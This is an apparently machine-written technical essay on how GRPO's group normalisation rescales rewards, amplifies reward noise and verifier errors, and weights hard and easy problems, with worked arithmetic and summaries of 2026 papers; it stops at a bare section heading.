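# Reward-scale invariance and noise amplification in group-normalised policy gradients

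## How group normalisation turns rewards into updates

Group normalisation is a step in training a model by reinforcement learning. The trainer samples a group of responses to the same prompt, gives each one a numerical reward, subtracts the group's average reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in their 2024 paper on the DeepSeekMath language model, made the step common. The arithmetic is the same whether a response is a text, an image, a driving plan or a complete run of a software agent.

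The subtraction has an old and fairly uncontroversial justification. The division is stranger because it removes the size of the reward differences from the update, so four responses whose scores differ only in the third decimal place can change the model as much as four that range from failure to success.

### The group and the advantage

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a *policy*: a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, with parameters $\theta$. The reward for a response may come from a *verifier*, a program that marks it right or wrong, or from a *learned reward model*, a neural network that has learned from human or AI judgements to give responses a score. A *policy gradient* then changes $\theta$ to make some responses more probable and others less. For a *group* of $G$ responses to one prompt, the update points along

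$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of response $y_i$ fastest. The *advantage* $A_i$ is a number that sets how far to move in that direction, or in the opposite direction if it is negative.

The simplest choice is to set $A_i = r_i$, the raw reward. This works on average, but if all rewards are positive, the update makes every sampled response more likely, even the bad ones, and learning depends on the good ones getting a slightly larger increase. Subtracting a baseline from the reward fixes this. The older algorithm PPO trains a second network to predict the expected reward and uses the prediction as its baseline, whereas GRPO uses the mean reward of the group instead of a second network. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi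 et al., 2026) restates the classical argument for using the group mean: when a response's reward depends on that response alone, the rewards of the others in its group are independent of it, so subtracting their mean lowers the variance of the update without changing its expected direction. (GRPO's mean includes the response's own reward, which only multiplies the expected update by $(G-1)/G$.) The paper is about rewards for diversity, where this argument fails because each reward depends on the whole group.

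GRPO then divides. With group mean $\mu$ and group standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_j r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_j (r_j-\mu)^2}, \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Implementations also clip the update once the policy has moved some way from the version that produced the responses. On the first update after sampling, the clipping has no effect, so the formula for $g$ holds exactly there.

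### What the division cancels

Replace every reward $r_i$ by $a r_i + b$, with $a > 0$. The mean becomes $a\mu + b$, each deviation from the mean becomes $a(r_i - \mu)$, and the standard deviation becomes $a\sigma$. The new advantage is therefore

$$A_i' = \frac{a(r_i-\mu)}{a\sigma+\varepsilon} = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma+\varepsilon/a}.$$

The shift $b$ cancels, and the scale $a$ appears only in $\varepsilon/a$. If both $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon/a$ are negligible beside $\sigma$, then $A_i' = A_i$. The *mean-only advantage* $r_i - \mu$, which the Dr. GRPO variant uses, also removes the shift but keeps the scale, so multiplying the rewards by ten multiplies the advantages by ten.

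Four responses with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 have a mean reward of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.118, so their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four responses with rewards 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 have a mean of 0.5015 and a standard deviation of 0.001118, so their advantages are the same if $\varepsilon$ is negligible. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would give advantages from −1.5 to 1.5 in the first group and from −0.0015 to 0.0015 in the second.

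More generally, the division fixes the total size of the advantages in advance. Since $\sum_i (r_i-\mu)^2 = G\sigma^2$ by definition, dividing each deviation by $\sigma$ gives

$$\sum_i A_i = 0, \qquad \sum_i A_i^2 = G$$

for every group whose rewards are not all equal. A limit on any single advantage follows. Suppose one response has advantage $x$. The other $G-1$ must sum to $-x$, and the smallest their squares can then sum to is $x^2/(G-1)$, which happens when they are all equal. So $x^2 + x^2/(G-1) \le G$, which rearranges to $|x| \le \sqrt{G-1}$. In a group of eight no advantage exceeds 2.65, and in a group of sixteen none exceeds 3.87.

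With two responses the limit is 1, and the only possible advantages are $+1$ and $-1$. As Gao and colleagues note in passing, the advantages then depend only on the sign of $r_1 - r_2$, not on its size.

The bound limits the advantage of a response with an outlier reward, but the outlier still distorts the advantages of the rest of the group. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows that as one reward in a group grows without limit, its advantage approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$, all the others approach $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$, and the differences among those others vanish. For example, if the rewards change from 0, 1, 2, 3 to 0, 1, 2, 100, the advantages become −0.60, −0.58, −0.55 and 1.73. The gap between the advantages of the responses that earned 0 and 2 shrinks from 1.79 to 0.05, although neither reward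 has changed.

### Groups with almost no spread

If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. If one reward then changes by a small amount, and $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the sum of the squared advantages jumps from zero to $G$ instead of growing gradually. For example, seven responses at 0.50 and one at 0.51 give that one response an advantage of 2.65 and the others −0.38 each, the same figures as for one correct answer and seven failures.

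Full-size advantages can still produce a small parameter update, because the update also depends on the gradients they multiply. If the eight responses are nearly identical in wording, their gradients are nearly the same, and because the advantages sum to zero, the contributions mostly cancel. When eight quite different responses earn nearly the same score, their gradients differ, so this cancellation does not occur.

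The constant $\varepsilon$ turns the jump into a slope, but usually a very steep one. The root-mean-square advantage in a group is $\sigma/(\sigma+\varepsilon)$, which is one half when the spread equals $\varepsilon$ and nine tenths when the spread is nine times $\varepsilon$. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, use $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ to train a model to recommend films, books and music. At that value, the advantages in the group with rewards from 0.500 to 0.503 are roughly ±1.23 and ±0.41, or 92% of what they would be without $\varepsilon$. So $\varepsilon$ suppresses differences of the order of rounding error, but barely reduces the advantages produced by differences of a thousandth.

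The constant's effect depends on its position as well as its value. In their outlier analysis, Li and colleagues place it under the square root, dividing by $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}$. A constant of $10^{-4}$ there begins to shrink the advantages noticeably when the spread is near 0.01, a hundred times higher than when the same constant is outside the root. It would cut the advantages of the 0.500-to-0.503 group to about ±0.15 and ±0.05. Two training runs with the same $\varepsilon$ can therefore treat near-ties quite differently. Multiplying the rewards by $a$ has the same effect as dividing an $\varepsilon$ outside the root by $a$, so a value that is harmless for rewards between 0 and 100 may be large for the same rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

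A smaller ambiguity is which standard deviation to use. The *population form* above divides the sum of squares by $G$. Some software uses the *sample form*, which divides by $G-1$ and gives a slightly larger result. This multiplies every advantage by $\sqrt{(G-1)/G}$, which is 0.71 for a group of two, 0.87 for a group of four, and 0.97 for a group of sixteen. The advantages in the worked example become ±1.16 and ±0.39, and their squares sum to $G-1$. If all groups have the same size, this factor is constant throughout the run and doesn't change how groups compare with each other.

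### Signal, noise and the weight of a group

A small reward difference is not a problem in itself. It may be real. The trouble starts when part of the reward has nothing to do with the quality that the reward should measure. Write

$$r_i = f_i + e_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the true quality of response $i$ and $e_i$ is *reward noise* with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, independent of $f_i$. An error common to the whole group would behave like the shift $b$ and cancel, so only noise that differs between responses counts here. The variance of the observed rewards is then $\mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2$, and group normalisation divides by the square root of that sum. It has no way of dividing by the signal alone. Noise accounts for a share $\tau^2/(\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2)$ of the squared advantages, and as the true differences shrink, that share approaches one while the total stays at $G$.

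The division leaves a group's signal-to-noise ratio unchanged, because every response's deviation is divided by the same number. It does change the group's weight relative to other groups in the same training batch.

Suppose a batch holds two prompts. The true quality of the responses has a standard deviation of 0.1 for the first prompt and 0.001 for the second. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 for both.

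| | Wide group | Narrow group |
|---|---|---|
| Observed standard deviation | 0.1005 | 0.01005 |
| Mean-only advantage: signal, noise | 0.1, 0.01 | 0.001, 0.01 |
| Normalised advantage: signal, noise | 0.995, 0.0995 | 0.0995, 0.995 |

The wide group has ten parts signal to one part noise, and the narrow group has the reverse, whether or not the trainer divides by the group's standard deviation. Group normalisation amplifies noise in the pooled batch by changing how much each group contributes. With mean-only advantages, the batch's squared signal is fifty times its squared noise, because the narrow group contributes little of either. After normalisation, signal and noise are equal, because the narrow group, which is almost entirely noise, has the same total weight as the wide group, which is almost entirely signal.

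The same arithmetic can favour dividing by the spread. Suppose the noise in the narrow group is also a hundred times smaller than in the wide one, as it would be if the two prompts' rewards were in different units. Both groups then have ten parts signal to one part noise, but with the mean-only advantage the narrow group contributes almost nothing to the update. Whether dividing helps therefore depends on whether the noise shrinks along with the signal, which a small spread alone doesn't show.

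The recommender experiments of Li and colleagues show how large the noise can be in practice. Film requests on Reddit had drawn replies from 5.3 people on average, though 41% had only one reply. For each request, the existing training recipe sampled one of the people who had replied and scored all eight sampled lists against the titles that person had named. The choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance of the advantages on film requests, 66% on books and 79% on music. Averaging the advantages over everyone who had replied reduces this noise at its source, which no choice of divisor could do, and it gained 0.93 points over three training seeds with the division still in place.

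They also show that how much harm the division can do depends on the kind of reward. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the group has eight members, the standard deviation of a non-constant group lies between 0.33 (one success or one failure) and 0.5 (an even split), so the division scales up one group by at most 1.51 times as much as another. With fractional rewards, the standard deviation can be much smaller. Suppose forty people replied to a request and a list earns the fraction of them who named its title. If one list in the group hits a title that a single person named and the other lists hit nothing, its reward is 1/40, but the division gives it the same advantage as if all forty had named the title. They call this fortyfold difference a worst case, not a typical one. One run with fractional rewards, on the language model Llama-3.2-3B, diverged after about 850 steps. That is limited evidence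 against the division, because the same kind of reward trained without trouble on another model once they controlled the length of the lists. On that model, scaling by group also worked better than *batch scaling*, which divides by one standard deviation for the whole batch.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drop the division entirely in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, arguing that it "amplifies the noise in dense rewards", meaning rewards that take many values instead of two. The two-group arithmetic supports this when the noise is about the same size for every prompt. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) interprets the division differently. For rewards of 0 or 1, it shows the division as making training maximise a transformed success rate instead of the success rate itself. The two readings are compatible, because weighting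 prompts by $1/\sigma$ sets how much each prompt matters, and noise is one reason those weights can be poorly chosen.

The weight $1/\sigma$ also changes the balance between the reward part of the update and any part that is not divided by $\sigma$. GRPO usually includes one such part, a penalty on the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model. If the reward part is $h/\sigma$ and the penalty part is $\beta k$, multiplying both by $\sigma$ gives $h$ and $\beta\sigma k$, so the penalty has an effective coefficient of $\beta\sigma$. This coefficient is smallest in the groups where the rewards differ least, which is where one might want the penalty to be strongest.

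Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, prove a version of this for training without labels, where the reward goes to answers that agree with the majority of the group. Such training tends to collapse onto one answer, which a bonus for rare answers can prevent. For policies with one leading answer, they calculate that a bonus inside the division needs a coefficient above $1/\log(G-1)$ to prevent collapse, and that a bonus outside it needs a coefficient two to three times larger. A larger coefficient would be expected outside the division because the standard deviation of 0/1 rewards is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the reward part. On competition mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the measured thresholds were around the predicted ones for both positions. The order of operations matters in the same way when a reward has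 several terms, so some methods use *per-component normalisation*, which scales each term within the group before adding them.

### What Adam cancels anyway

Between the gradient and the parameters stands the optimiser. Training of this kind commonly uses Adam or its close variant AdamW, as Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, note. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient $g_t$ and one of its square:

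$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2.$$

Adam then moves the parameter by the learning rate times $\hat m_t/(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon_{\text{Adam}})$, where the hats mark a correction for starting the averages at zero. If every gradient since the start of the run is multiplied by a constant $\phi > 0$, then $m_t$ is multiplied by $\phi$ and $v_t$ by $\phi^2$, so the ratio $\hat m_t/\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ stays the same.

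Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) apply this to rewards in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, a short paper at the ACL conference. With no KL penalty or other regularising term, and with $\epsilon_{\text{Adam}}$ negligible, multiplying all rewards in the run by one constant leaves the Adam update unchanged. They prove this but report no experiment that rescales rewards to check how closely real training follows it. They also explain when the result does not hold. A KL penalty does not grow with the rewards, so rescaling them changes the balance between reward and penalty. And although $\epsilon_{\text{Adam}}$ is $10^{-8}$ by default in PyTorch, some reinforcement learning code sets it to $10^{-5}$, which can be comparable to small gradients.

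The derivation holds each response's weight in the loss fixed while the rewards grow, which fits methods that compute advantages by subtracting only the group mean. In methods that also divide by the group's standard deviation, the weight contains $1/\sigma$ and shrinks as the rewards grow, so the reward scale cancels before Adam is applied. The conclusion holds for those methods for this simpler reason, even with a KL penalty.

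*CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds two more exceptions: Adam does not cancel a factor that enters partway through a run, or one that changes how often *gradient clipping*, a cap on the gradient's length, takes effect. The paper's own method weights the words of correct and wrong responses differently. Only the ratio between the two average weights affects the update, so Zhao, Xie and colleagues set the averages nearly equal, at 0.196 and 0.200, and disregard their overall level.

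In the two-group batch above, the mean-only advantages have typical sizes of 0.1005 and 0.01005, compared with 1 for both groups after normalisation. Adam largely makes up for the lower overall level but not for the ten-to-one ratio, because it acts only after both groups have been combined into one gradient. (Adam rescales each parameter separately, so two prompts that affected entirely different parameters would end up with more equal updates, but responses from one model share most of their parameters.) Under Adam, dropping the division therefore mainly restores the relative sizes of the updates between prompts. It also has some effect over time. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, a value that Fontana and colleagues use in an example, the average of squared gradients reaches back about twenty steps. If the spread of rewards declines slowly over hundreds of steps, Adam therefore mostly cancels the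 effect on update size, but it does not cancel the effect of a sudden decline.

None of this holds for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which just multiplies the gradient by the learning rate. The difference matters because SGD can match or outperform AdamW in training with verifiable rewards, according to a 2026 finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that Wang and colleagues cite. With SGD, removing the division from groups whose typical spread is 0.1 cuts the reward part of the update about tenfold. It also changes the weights between prompts, so a comparison at one fixed learning rate mixes the two effects.

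## Right-or-wrong answers to maths problems

On maths problems with a known answer, group normalisation has no small reward differences to enlarge. The verifier compares a response's final answer with the reference answer and returns 1 or 0, so any two rewards in a group are either equal or a full point apart. Reward noise here consists of occasional verifier errors, which turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0.

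If $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, the group mean is $k/G$ and the group standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

which approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in a large group, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the problem. Dividing the deviations $1-k/G$ and $-k/G$ by $\sigma$ gives the two advantages

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

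For a group of eight:

| Correct responses | $\sigma$ | Normalised advantage: correct, wrong | Mean-only advantage: correct, wrong | Factor $1/\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.331 | 2.65, −0.38 | 0.875, −0.125 | 3.02 |
| 2 | 0.433 | 1.73, −0.58 | 0.750, −0.250 | 2.31 |
| 3 | 0.484 | 1.29, −0.77 | 0.625, −0.375 | 2.07 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 1.00, −1.00 | 0.500, −0.500 | 2.00 |

With seven correct responses the picture reverses: each correct one gets 0.38 and the single wrong one gets −2.65.

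Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, write the whole update for such a group in one line. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ over the correct responses and $\bar s_-$ the average over the wrong ones. The correct responses together contribute $\frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{1-k/G}{\sigma}\,\bar s_+ = \sigma \bar s_+$, and the wrong ones contribute $-\sigma \bar s_-$. So

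$$g = \sigma(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-) \ \text{ with the division}, \qquad g = \sigma^2(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-) \ \text{ without it}.$$

They conclude that the standard deviation is the size of the update, which is true in their one-parameter example because $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ always equals 1. In a real model, the length of this difference also varies. If the gradients of the eight responses were perpendicular and equally long, the length of the difference would be proportional to $1/\sigma$, and every mixed group would move the model equally far after normalisation. Real responses to one problem presumably fall between these two cases.

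### When the verifier is wrong

Suppose all eight responses are wrong. If the verifier rejects them all, the group contributes nothing. If it accepts one by mistake, that response gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, just as if the model had found a rare correct solution to a hard problem. Without division by the standard deviation, the wrongly accepted response's advantage falls to 0.875. But the advantages in an evenly split group also halve, so the wrongly accepted response loses only a third of its weight relative to that group.

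El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, measured how often such errors occur when a learned reward model stands in for an exact check. They used two such models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and turned the scores into verdicts with a threshold. One accepted 21.6% of wrong answers and rejected 32.4% of correct ones; the other accepted 2.0% and rejected 39.2%. If the errors were independent, the first would accept at least one of eight wrong responses 86% of the time and the second 15% of the time. The second would also reject at least one of eight correct responses 98% of the time. (The wrong answers in this test were correct solutions with altered numbers. A model's own mistakes may be harder to spot.)

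The effect of such errors over a whole run depends on whether they follow a pattern. If the verifier accepts wrong responses at random, every response to a problem the model cannot solve has the same expected reward, so the resulting updates average out and only add noise to training. Errors that depend on the wording are worse. El Mansouri and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models used as judges accepted wrong solutions because they contained stock phrases about solving the problem step by step. Responses with such a phrase are rewarded every time, so the updates favouring it add up, and they are largest per response while the phrase is still rare in the group.

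The correction that El Mansouri and colleagues propose is for random errors. They assume that the verifier accepts a wrong response with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a correct one with probability $\rho^-$, whatever the response contains. With a true reward $r^*$ of 0 or 1, the expected observed reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*,$$

and a problem with true success rate $p$ appears to have success rate $\mu = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)p$. Without the division, the expected update shrinks by the factor $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. With the division, it shrinks by

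$$(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{\mu(1-\mu)}}.$$

With $\rho^+ = 0.2$ and $\rho^- = 0.1$, the mean-only update keeps 70% of its size on every problem. The normalised update also keeps 70% when half of the model's attempts are correct, but only 36% when 5% are correct. In the 5% case, the errors raise the standard deviation of the rewards from 0.22 to 0.42. Random errors therefore partly undo the extra weight that dividing by the standard deviation gives to hard problems.

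Supervised learning has a standard remedy for labels with known error rates, which is to replace the observed reward by

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}.$$

At the rates above, a 1 becomes 1.143 and a 0 becomes −0.286, and the average of $\hat r$ over the verifier's errors equals the true reward. Under group normalisation this accomplishes nothing, since it only shifts and rescales the rewards, and both changes cancel. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore change the divisor as well. They take the sample variance $s^2$ of the corrected rewards in the group and subtract the part that the errors add on average:

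$$Z = s^2 - \frac{\bar r\,\rho^-(1-\rho^-) + (1-\bar r)\,\rho^+(1-\rho^+)}{(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)^2},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group mean of $\hat r$. On average $Z$ equals the variance of the true rewards, and the method divides by $\sqrt Z$, with a small floor $\epsilon$ in case $Z$ is negative.

This aims to restore the scale of the signal over many groups. It does not protect against a single false success, and in small groups it can make the effect of one worse. Suppose the verifier, with the same error rates, accepts one response in a group of eight. If all eight were wrong, 1.6 false acceptances would be expected, so a single acceptance is little evidence that the model solved the problem. But $Z$ is −0.087, so the floor $\epsilon$ is used instead, and the accepted response gets an advantage of $1.25/\sqrt{\epsilon}$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ that is 12.5, compared with 2.65 under ordinary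 group normalisation. In an evenly split group, the corrected method gives a correct response an advantage of only 1.27.

The experiments are encouraging but hard to interpret. With artificial errors at these rates, the small model Qwen3-0.6B reached 75.73% on GSM8K after normalised training, compared with 78.38% when every verdict was correct. The full correction raised accuracy to 77.88%, recovering most of the loss. With the two reward models, it raised accuracy from 76.47% to 79.12% and from 72.37% to 75.18%.

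El Mansouri and colleagues also tried normalising the corrected rewards by those rewards' own ordinary standard deviation, which should give the same advantages as no correction. With the first reward model, this version scored 72.82%, 3.65 points below the uncorrected run. They take the drop as confirmation that the method needs both its parts. But their own cancellation argument implies that the two runs used the same algorithm, so the gap, which is larger than either gain from the full correction, more likely reflects chance or some detail of the implementation.

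Without the division, the correction multiplies every advantage by the same constant, $1/(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)$, because the experiments use one pair of error rates for all problems. This is equivalent to raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty, though Adam would cancel most of the learning-rate increase. With the correction, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 69.40% to 71.17% for Qwen3-0.6B at $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and $\rho^- = 0.2$, and from 48.38% to 56.34% at 0.4 and 0.5, where the constant is ten. For Llama-3.2-1B it rose from 59.84% to 71.04% at 0.1 and 0.2, above the 65.69% that the same model reached with perfect verdicts. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. A run on the uncorrected rewards with a smaller KL coefficient would show how much of the gain comes from the weaker KL penalty.

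These results give no evidence that dividing by the standard deviation makes verifier errors more damaging. Without correction, Qwen3-0.6B scored 76.47% and 72.37% with the two reward models when advantages were normalised, and 72.61% and 70.90% with Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also drops a division by response length, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the standard deviation.

### The weight of hard and easy problems

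The best-known objection to dividing by the group's standard deviation in maths training is that it gives too much weight to problems the model almost always or almost never solves. Liu and colleagues, who introduced Dr. GRPO in March 2025, called this a question-level difficulty bias. It arises even when every answer is graded correctly.

The bias follows from the gradient. For one problem with success rate $p$, the expected mean-only update is $\nabla_\theta p$, up to a constant that depends on the group size. In a large group, dividing by the standard deviation turns this into

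$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big),$$

because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Without the division, training climbs the average success rate over all problems. With it, training climbs the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, which is the transformed success rate that *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* identified. An improvement from 5% to 10% then counts 1.9 times as much as one from 50% to 55%, and so does an improvement from 90% to 95%.

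Both objectives are highest when the model solves every problem. They differ in which problems training favours before that point, and in which remain unsolved if the model cannot learn them all. "Too much weight" therefore means too much for someone who wants the highest average accuracy. Someone who cares more about starting to solve hard problems might want the extra weight, though the division gives just as much to problems the model has nearly mastered.

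The arcsine objective also overstates the extra weight that small groups give to hard problems. With an infinitely large group, a problem with a 5% success rate gets 2.29 times the weight of one with a 50% success rate, per point of improvement. With eight responses, the standard deviation of a group containing both correct and incorrect responses cannot fall below 0.331, and most groups on the hard problem contain no correct responses. When averaged over the possible numbers of correct responses, the ratio falls to 1.33.

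Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. They treated each problem's observed success rate as $p$ and calculated what share of the total gradient would come from problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. In the large-group limit, the division raised this share from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

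The simulation gave each of 6,000 problems its own single parameter, took starting success rates from Big-Math, and ran for 150 steps. The hardest quarter of the problems reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Some of that difference may come from larger steps, since the division at least doubles every update at a given learning rate. The problems also share no parameters, so progress on one cannot hurt another. The simulation therefore leaves out the trade-offs that would make the weighting matter most in a language model.

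### The curvature defence

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division as a way to choose a suitable step size for each problem. Their argument is based on curvature, which measures how quickly a slope changes. A gradient step is reliable only while the slope stays close to its starting value, so the standard step size is the inverse of the curvature. If problems differ in curvature, a single step size is too long for some and needlessly short for others.

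The curvature of the success rate $p$ on a problem, as a function of the model's parameters, is provably at most $4X^2 p(1-p)$, where $X$ bounds the size of the features that the policy uses. Near $p=0$ or $p=1$ the success rate is almost flat, so longer steps are safe as long as they stay in the flat region. Because a long step can leave that region, the step size should depend on a bound that holds over a neighbourhood containing the whole step. There the curvature is at most $\tfrac52 X^2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which leads to dividing by the standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, rather than by the variance, $p(1-p)$, as the first bound alone would suggest.

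The proof needs several simplifications:

- The policy is log-linear, meaning that each response's log-probability is a fixed linear function of the parameters, apart from the normalising term.
- Every problem has exactly one correct output.
- The trainer knows each gradient and each standard deviation exactly, and uses plain gradient ascent without a KL penalty.
- The features of different problems are orthogonal, so a step on one problem leaves all the others unchanged.

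Under these assumptions, suppose a run without the division takes $T$ steps on $n$ problems, starting from a success rate of $p_0$. The smallest expected squared gradient it reaches on a problem is then at most $2n(1-p_0)X^2/T$. With the division, this bound is multiplied by $\tfrac52$ times the average standard deviation on that problem over the run. Averaged over problems, this factor is below 1 whenever the average standard deviation is below 0.4. The standard deviation is 0.4 at a success rate of 20% or 80% and never exceeds 0.5, so the condition fails only when most problems are of middling difficulty.

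A smaller upper bound does not guarantee a faster run, and a small gradient does not mean the model has solved the problem, because the gradient also vanishes when the success rate is close to zero. More importantly for noise, the theory assumes that every verdict and gradient is exact. It can explain why flat problems allow longer steps, but it cannot be used to weigh that benefit against the harm of amplifying a false verdict.

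Ge and colleagues checked the assumptions on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They found a correlation of 0.41 between a problem's reward variance and a proxy for its curvature when both were measured at the same point in training, and essentially none when they were measured at different points. The gradients of different problems were nearly orthogonal at first but became less so as training went on, so the orthogonality assumption holds better early in the run than at the end.

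They split the GSM8K problems into an easy and a hard set and trained this model for 500 iterations with groups of eight. In the first hundred iterations, accuracy was about the same with and without the division. Many groups were all right or all wrong, and the mixed groups had similar success rates, so there was little to reweight. Between iterations 100 and 300, the success rates spread out and the normalised runs pulled ahead of the mean-only runs, by about 3 points on the easy set and 7 on the hard set. After that, the lead stopped growing. Accuracy on the easy set was approaching its ceiling, and the gradients of different problems had begun to interfere on both sets.

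These phases fit the theory's emphasis on differences between problems better than they fit its convergence condition. The factor in the bound was already below 1 in the first hundred iterations, when the methods performed equally well. Ge and colleagues accept this and add that the factors $1/\sigma$ must also differ among the problems that still produce mixed groups.

### Group, batch or no scaling

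Batch scaling subtracts each group's own mean but divides by a single number for the whole batch, which Ge and colleagues compute from all the rewards in the batch. Advantages keep the same relative sizes across groups as mean-only advantages, while their overall scale adapts during training. In their recommender study, Li and colleagues cite REINFORCE++ and Mistral's 2025 report on its Magistral model as examples of this approach.

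With 0/1 rewards and groups of eight, the relative weight of two mixed groups can also differ between group and batch scaling by a factor of at most 1.51. For an even group size $G$, this limit is $G/(2\sqrt{G-1})$, which is 2.07 for sixteen responses and 4.03 for sixty-four. Larger groups give a better estimate of each problem's success rate, but dividing by the group's standard deviation can then weight problems more unequally. Graded rewards have no such limit at any group size.

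Ge and colleagues compared all three options, with three training seeds each. The figures are final accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations across seeds:

| Model and test | Group scaling | Batch scaling | No scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K easy | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 95.1 ± 0.6 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K hard | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 84.2 ± 1.5 |
| 1.5B, MATH level 2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 | 55.7 ± 1.1 | 54.1 ± 1.3 |
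| 7B, MATH levels 1–5, training problems | 85.9 ± 0.6 | 85.4 ± 0.6 | 86.1 ± 0.6 |

MATH is a set of competition problems at five levels of difficulty. All the 1.5B runs used the learning rate that worked best for training without scaling, so the choice of learning rate did not favour scaling.

On the smaller model, group scaling scored highest in every test, 1.1 to 2.6 points ahead of batch scaling. This advantage is consistent but not large compared with the variation between seeds. Batch scaling scored 1.0 to 1.6 points higher than no scaling, although the two differ only by a factor common to the whole batch, and AdamW should cancel most of that factor. Either changes in the factor during training matter more than expected, or differences of about a point are within the noise of these experiments.

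On the 7B model, the three options were indistinguishable. The model solved 68% of the training problems before training, which left few mixed groups, and those had similar success rates. Ge and colleagues also trained the 7B model on only MATH levels 3 to 5 and tested it on AMC competition problems. Group scaling ended about 2 points ahead of batch scaling and 6 ahead of no scaling, but the comparison used a single seed and a small test.

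Li and colleagues' recommender study shows a similar pattern outside maths. With 0/1 rewards and groups of eight, group scaling gave recall 0.69 points higher than batch scaling on a two-billion-parameter model, but made no clear difference on larger models.

Choosing better problems may matter more than choosing a divisor. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math, 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong. No form of scaling can produce a learning signal from those groups, so DAPO discards them and samples replacements. In a related approach, Ge and colleagues drew each problem with a probability proportional to a running estimate of its standard deviation. This scored 87.1% on the 7B training problems, one point higher than no scaling and 1.2 points higher than ordinary group scaling.

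Their variant also weakens the conflict between the curvature defence and the difficulty objection. If a trainer samples problems in proportion to $\sigma$ and then divides their updates by $\sigma$, the two factors cancel on average. The expected update then follows the gradient of the average success rate again, instead of the arcsine objective, while each step keeps the length justified by the curvature defence. The cancellation is only approximate, because the running estimate comes from a few groups of eight and lags behind the model.

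All these limits depend on the reward being either 0 or 1, and a small change to a maths reward can remove them. DARLING, Li and colleagues' method for rewarding diversity together with quality, multiplies each response's reward by a diversity score between 0 and 1. The score is based on the share of other responses in the group that differ from that response in meaning. In their maths experiments with 4- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, a wrong answer still earned 0, but a correct one could earn anything up to 1.

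Suppose all eight responses are correct and two of them are equivalent. If the reward depended only on correctness, the group would contribute nothing to the gradient. If DARLING uses the shares directly, the two equivalent responses receive rewards of 6/7 and the other six receive 1, so the standard deviation is 0.062. Group normalisation would give the two an advantage of −1.73, the same as two wrong answers would get in a group with six correct ones. DARLING does not divide by the standard deviation, so their advantage is only −0.11.

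## Chat answers scored by a learned reward model

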